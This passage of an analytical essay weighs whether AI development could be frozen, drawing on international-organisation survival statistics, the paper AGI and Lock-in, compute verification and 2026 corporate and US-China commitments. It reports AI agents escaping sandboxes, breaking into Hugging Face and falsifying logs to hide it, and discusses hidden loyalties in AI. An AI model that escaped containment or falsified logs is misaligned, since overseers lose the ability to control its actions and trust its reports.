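
AI Impacts says the biggest doubt is who would have captured all this value. If the whole world would benefit from a cooler climate, no single company or country could collect the trillions, and the actual incentive might have been nearer $10 billion. The cases of the Tokugawa lords and the krill fleets also suggest that the pressure on a freeze depends on what someone would gain by breaking it, which may be much less than what society would gain.

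Unlike the seven, these three cases show long restraint without a treaty or an all-powerful ruler. But none goes back much further than sixty years, and the sample is even smaller. AI Impacts also lists candidates it has not investigated, including ozone-destroying chemicals, airships and the genetic engineering of humans.

### The deaths of international organisations

Scholars have much better statistics on how long international organisations last. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018), in *Death of international organizations*, followed 561 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 (39%) had died. Those had lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them had died within two decades of their founding.

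The figure of 23 years leaves out the surviving organisations, some of which may last for centuries, so it is not a life expectancy. Cooperation also sometimes continued after an organisation died. A successor replaced 61 of the organisations, and 40 merged with another body or became part of one. Members dissolved 58, let 48 fall into disuse and allowed the treaties of four to expire. These 110, about a fifth of all the organisations, ended outright.

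Size and purpose both mattered. Global organisations had a death rate of 28%, against 41% for regional ones. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's statistical model, each extra member state multiplies the risk of death at any given time by

e^(−0.032) ≈ 0.97,

so ten extra members cut the risk by about 27%. A large membership may partly be a sign of success, since states join organisations that work. Technical and scientific bodies also did well. Of the 19 that existed in 1914, only two died during the First World War or the decade after it, compared with six of the ten economic bodies and both of the security bodies.

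*What kills international organisations?* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2020) identifies outside shocks as a leading immediate cause of death. In the ten years from 1914, 35% of existing organisations died. The rate was 27% a decade during and after the Second World War, compared with about 6% in the relatively calm 1980s. Young organisations were the most likely to die, and 55% of those less than ten years old did so between 1939 and 1949.

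A rough calculation shows how much the bad decades matter. Suppose that an organisation faces a 6% risk of death in a calm decade and 30% in a violent one. Its chance of surviving a century with eight calm decades and two violent ones is

0.94^8 × 0.70^2 ≈ 30%.

If all ten decades were calm, the chance would be about 54%. An older organisation would probably have a better chance, because the risk falls with age and levels off at around fifty years.

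Several of these findings agree with the seven cases. The naval treaties dealt with security, had few members and were short-lived, ending during a struggle for power in East Asia. The three surviving treaties have many more members and have lasted more than fifty years. Outside shocks also helped to end the Tokugawa controls and many of the guilds, which French armies abolished.

The evidence on strong enforcement is mixed, as it is in the seven cases. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni expected organisations with central monitoring and enforcement to survive better, but those that died between 1939 and 1949 had slightly more of both than the survivors. The European Commission for the Danube could collect tolls, borrow money and issue binding rules. These powers helped it through a financial crisis in 1866 but did not protect it in 1940, when Germany declared it dissolved, or after the war, when the Soviet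 Union refused to restore it.

*The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that major organisations die at much lower rates than minor ones, though 21 major ones have died since 1815. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that the risk of death rises with the share of members that leave. Japan was one of five parties to the Washington treaty, while North Korea was one of more than 190 members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The same study finds that organisations often survive the departure of a region's dominant power, which in many cases returns after reforms, but Japan did not return to the naval limits.

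These statistics can include organisations that still exist in name but do very little, which the political scientist Julia Gray calls "zombies". A similar study in 1500 would have counted the Ming sea ban as active, though it had little effect by then.

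## Where AI differs from the historical cases

Every freeze described earlier depended on people to maintain it, and people take bribes, change their minds and die. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove this dependence and let an institution last for millions of years. If they are right, the short lives of past institutions are a poor guide to the distant future. But nobody can build such an institution yet, and AI is in several ways harder to freeze than battleships were.

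### An institution run by machines

By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. An institution that used it to last would first have to preserve its goals. Written constitutions leave gaps, but an AI system could store a detailed understanding of what the founders wanted and apply it to cases they never imagined. Copies would protect the record from damage. Suppose that each copy has a 1% chance of an error in a given place, and that a computer corrects errors by majority vote. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is

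3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

and with five copies it is about 0.00001.

The institution would also need staff who stuck to those goals. It could test AI officials in simulations, reset them regularly to an earlier state, and have several of them vote on hard decisions. The paper presents this part with less confidence, because nobody yet knows how to reliably give AI systems the intended goals.

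Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies. If most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop a rival from emerging.

*AGI and Lock-in* is mainly about whether lock-in is feasible. It says little about how likely people are to bring it about, and it warns that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe.

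Majority voting corrects errors only if they are independent. AI officials that share the same training may all drift in the same direction, and a vote would then confirm their mistake. The paper suggests giving them different backgrounds, and claims only that voting would remove drift that is effectively random. For other kinds of drift, a cautious institution could keep its officials away from confusing new ideas, or even halt philosophy and technological progress. This might well work, but few people would want to live under such restrictions.

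### Would AI remove the old causes of instability?

The paper names four things that have destabilised governments in the past: foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological or social change, and internal rebellion.

The paper uses Tokugawa Japan as an example of the effect of foreign intervention. It relies on the popular account in which Japan almost completely suppressed guns, but the shogunate did change course after Perry arrived. The paper says foreign intervention would no longer be a threat if something like a world government united the world. That is true, but politicians would have to unite it. An institution that covered half the world would still face pressure from the other half, however loyal its machines were.

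AGI might make such a union easier. Governments that distrust each other could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise and give those systems the power to do it. This would supply the higher authority that treaties between rivals have always lacked. But each government would first need to be sure that the other had not built a secret loyalty into the software, and nobody knows how to check that.

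Deaths and successions mattered in some of the historical cases. In Ming China, officials ended the great voyages after a child became emperor, and the court legalised some private sea trade when a new emperor took the throne in 1567. In Japan, the naval treaties lost their ablest defender when Katō Tomosaburō died. AI officials would not age, but it is unclear how much difference this would make. The paper cites Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but also Anders Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

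Technological and social change weakened the guilds when industry moved to the countryside. According to the paper, this cause of decline should fade once people have invented all the major technologies. Until then, a dominant coalition could adopt any new technique before a weaker group could use it to win. For AI safety, this part of the argument is nearly circular. A government that wanted to prevent AGI could not use AGI to enforce the ban. It could at most stop people from building more dangerous systems by using one it already trusted.

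Internal rebellion helped to end the shogunate, and revolution ended the French guilds. If AI systems ran the army and the police, and really were loyal, rebels would have no officers to win over. This is the most alarming part of the argument, because the same systems would protect a tyranny just as well.

The paper's list is about governments, and some freezes failed in other ways. Ming officials took bribes to ignore smugglers, which an AI inspector presumably would not do. But better enforcement would not have saved the naval treaties, because Japan gave proper notice before leaving. Nor would it have stopped the rush to build cruisers, which the rules allowed. An AI system that knew what the drafters wanted might have objected to the cruisers, but the drafters disagreed about what they wanted.

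The claim therefore holds up fairly well if someone has already built trustworthy AGI and most of the world has agreed on what it should enforce. AI safety institutions founded now will have neither advantage, so the record of ordinary human institutions is still the better guide for them.

### What makes AI harder to freeze

AI improves much faster than governments revise treaties. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has found that the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles within months. Task length gives some idea of the pace, though it is not a direct measure of danger. A capability that doubled every six months would grow about a thousandfold in the five years between review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

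A limit on computing power would also weaken with age. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that continued for five years, developers would need

2^(60/8) ≈ 180

times less computing power to reach the same level. To hold capability steady, a treaty would have to lower its cap by the same factor, while members with growing AI industries objected to every cut.

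Software is also easy to copy. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and notice when some is missing, but a thief who copies an AI model leaves the original where it was. Suppose that ten organisations hold a dangerous model and that each has a 3% chance a year of losing a copy to thieves. The chance that at least one copy escapes within ten years is

1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95%.

Someone who stole an AI model would still need chips to run it. But a freeze would make the theft worse in one respect, because no newer models would make the stolen one obsolete.

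Some governments want AI models to spread, and nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have downloaded it. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping has urged countries to use open-source AI and proposed a shared open-source community for the BRICS countries, as an alternative to expensive Western systems.

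The same AI system can also do both useful and dangerous work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents test its defences in the autumn by trying to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws, which the company fixed. A ban on AI systems capable of breaking out would have prevented that test. Civilian and military uses of uranium are easier to separate, because enrichment can be measured and power stations normally use a much lower grade than bombs do.

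Unlike battleships, AI systems can also break rules without anyone telling them to. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. A government attacked this way by a rival's system might not be able to tell whether the attack was an accident or a deliberate violation. The agreement would soon collapse if the government punished every accident, but excusing them all would let a rival pass off deliberate violations as accidents.

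The most serious difference may be that a lead in AI could be decisive. In the simple model of restraint, a party that cheats gets T a year until the others find out, and P a year in open rivalry afterwards. Suppose instead that there is a chance q that the cheat has by then gained a lead nobody can close, worth W a year. After discovery it can expect, on average,

qW + (1 − q)P.

If this comes to more than R, the yearly value of mutual restraint, the threat of open rivalry no longer deters anyone. The turning point is

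q = (R − P) / (W − P).

With the earlier values of R = 3 and P = 1, and a lead worth 5 a year, restraint fails once the chance of a decisive lead passes 50%. If the lead is worth 21 a year, restraint fails once that chance passes 10%. Inspectors can still help by catching cheating early, when a decisive lead is less likely, but catching it afterwards is of little use.

Restraint depends on what leaders believe about a lead in AI, even though such a lead may not be decisive. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years and could not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official quoted by VOA, says that the United States is ahead in AI and that China is close enough to think it can catch up. A freeze is unattractive to both countries, since the United States would have to stop while it was winning and China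 would have to accept second place.

### What makes it easier

Very few companies can build the most advanced AI. Six American firms signed the White House's voluntary accord in September 2026, compared with the five countries that signed the Washington naval treaty. No Chinese developer signed the accord, and including them would add more parties, though probably not many.

Those companies depend on a narrow supply of chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest features. Governments can use this dependence to restrict access to AI computing power, as the United States already does. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, is the best that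 China may buy under licence. In November the Commerce Department tightened the rules on data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese customers.

This advantage may not last, because a country that cannot rely on buying chips has good reason to learn to make them, as the lord of Sendai had with guns. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s because it was building up its own chip industry. He thought that industry was probably many years behind, but he had an obvious reason to play down the competition.

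Training the largest models also takes thousands of chips running for weeks or months. The data centres that house them can use as much electricity as a city and, like battleships, are hard to hide.

A developer that ignores a safety limit may be the first to suffer for it. OpenAI interrupted its training twice in 2026 after its systems misbehaved, although no law required it to. If cheating endangers the cheater, the temptation T is smaller than it looks. But the Soviet Union continued its germ weapons program after the accident at Sverdlovsk, so danger at home does not always restrain a government.

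### Checking a limit on computing power

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a RAND report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, is probably the most detailed recent study of how governments might check one another's AI work. It describes six largely independent approaches. One uses security features built into AI chips, two attach separate monitoring devices to the chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers.

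Several imperfect checks can be much better than one. If each of the six missed half of all violations, and their failures were unrelated, a violation would escape all of them only

0.5^6 ≈ 1.6%

of the time. In practice some failures would be related, because a government that could deceive one set of inspectors might deceive another. Baker and colleagues also caution that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices, and that the whole system would need protection against abuse by whoever ran it.

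Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose that a country declares all its chips but secretly uses 1% of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors can tell what a chip has been doing and choose 300 at random, their chance of finding at least one of the guilty chips is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

Both assumptions are hard to satisfy. Random checks of declared chips would not detect an undeclared data centre, and Iraq deceived nuclear inspectors by keeping facilities undeclared. Inspectors would also need to learn what a chip had computed without learning the developer's secrets, and nobody has yet tested a method for this against a government determined to cheat.

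Developers may not need one large site either. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion parameters on computers spread over three continents. The model was tiny compared with the leading ones, and training over long distances is still less convenient, but this is a reason not to rely on satellite photographs of large buildings to detect training.

A lower cap is harder to enforce. In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would require monitoring of every cluster with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips or the equivalent. Sixteen H100s fit in two large servers. Governments can probably find a data centre the size of a factory, but they would have far more trouble finding two servers in a basement.

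A pause of a year or two on the largest training runs looks much easier to verify than a cap meant to last for decades. Inspectors could verify a short pause using chip sales, electricity records and visits to known sites. Verifying the longer cap would require technology that does not exist yet, and more of it every year.

### Restraint as it stood in December 2026

Companies and governments made several promises of restraint in 2026 and broke or dropped at least one.

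| Commitment | What it restrains | Who enforces it | Who can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, until February | Development without adequate safeguards | Anthropic | Anthropic, which dropped it |
| OpenAI's pauses, August and September | Training of its most capable models | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Calls for a slower pace, September | Nothing yet | Nobody | Nobody has joined anything |
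| White House accord, September | How six companies monitor their models | The companies and the auditors they hire | Any of the six |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September | Nothing; the two sides share warnings and testing methods | Nobody | Either government |
| Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI, November | Major military action without a human decision | Each government, for itself | Either government |

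Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version it adopted in February no longer commits it to pause when it has no significant lead over its competitors. Dafoe's account of competition predicts this, since a company that stops alone falls behind. Anthropic could reply that its pause would achieve little if less careful companies continued. Both points suggest that one company's promise cannot replace an agreement among several.

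OpenAI's pauses stopped some work. In August, Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that one of its upcoming models, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking ability. OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that this second pause ended on 1 October.

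OpenAI decided for itself when its systems were safe enough to continue. In a pilot review, METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, found further weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported in October that neither group had verified this. The pauses are evidence that a leading company will stop for days or weeks when it is alarmed, but much weaker evidence that it would stop for a year while its rivals carried on.

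*US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in September and that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. It is unusual for three competitors to agree on this, and each may sincerely want to slow down if the others do. But endorsing the idea did not oblige any of them to slow down.

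The White House accord followed on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to monitor their models, set up internal oversight teams, hire external auditors and report to independent committees of their boards. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the one-page accord is voluntary. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president called the approach corporate "self-policing".

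Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-chosen auditor and no single testing method. Auditors who depend on AI companies for their fees may be as lenient as guild inspectors were. The government has since set some dates, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027.

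The task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that it told AI companies to disclose incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". The accord is not a freeze, because it sets no limit on what the companies may build. But any future limit would need auditors and incident reports, and governments could build on these, as they built on an existing nuclear agency for the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

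The United States and China have agreed to even less. In September they announced regular talks and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to reveal. The technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report incidents, and then agree on a threshold for sharing them.

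*The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that American officials kept export controls on chips out of the preparatory talks. This was probably sensible, since an argument about chips could have ended the talks. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A hotline can do that without either country giving up anything it wants to build.

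The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November is the closest thing to a lasting limit. Bessent, the main source for it, first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then gave a much narrower version, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". Neither government could easily check the other's compliance, because an outsider cannot see whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's choice. The understanding may hold anyway, since both leaders presumably want to keep control of their own forces.

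Trump has little interest in going further. At the same summit he told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

### The case against a lasting freeze

The arguments against a freeze deserve an answer, even though much of the opposition comes from people who profit from AI. AI may speed up medical research, and if it does, a delay would mean that some people die sooner than they otherwise would have. Trump's description of the technology as "almost completely good" is too confident, but even someone who thinks it is half good should consider the benefits that a freeze would give up.

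Bessent argues that American companies must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. A freeze that bound careful developers more tightly than careless ones could leave everyone less safe. This is a good argument against the United States stopping alone, but a weaker one against an agreement that China also keeps. Nobody has yet shown that China would keep such an agreement.

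The end of a freeze could also be dangerous. If developers spent five years improving their methods under a fixed cap and the agreement then collapsed, they could use all those improvements at once on chips they already owned. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, this could be equivalent to having 180 times as much computing power. Capability would jump in months instead of rising over years, leaving society less time to adjust. A freeze that also slowed research into better methods would reduce this risk, but governments would have to police what scientists study as well as what they build.

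The strongest enforcement would also give somebody enormous power. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution that would watch everyone closely enough to stop rivals from building weapons of mass destruction or an organisation as strong as itself. If its founders were wrong about something important, nobody else could correct them.

These objections seem decisive against a permanent, general freeze on AI, at least while people understand the technology so poorly. They are weaker against a narrow limit, such as keeping machines from launching nuclear weapons, or a short pause with a clear condition for ending it. But people who would profit from lifting even these limits will try sooner if the limits are easier to lift.

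Rejecting every lasting institution would not guarantee an open future either. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that some group would lock in its own values for good, the chance of its happening within a thousand years would be

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

Nobody knows the real figure, and it may change from year to year. But it gives people who fear tyranny some reason to want a few durable rules. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests an institution that resists all but a few kinds of change that its founders endorse, such as democratic votes and moral reflection, though the founders would still have to decide who gets to vote.
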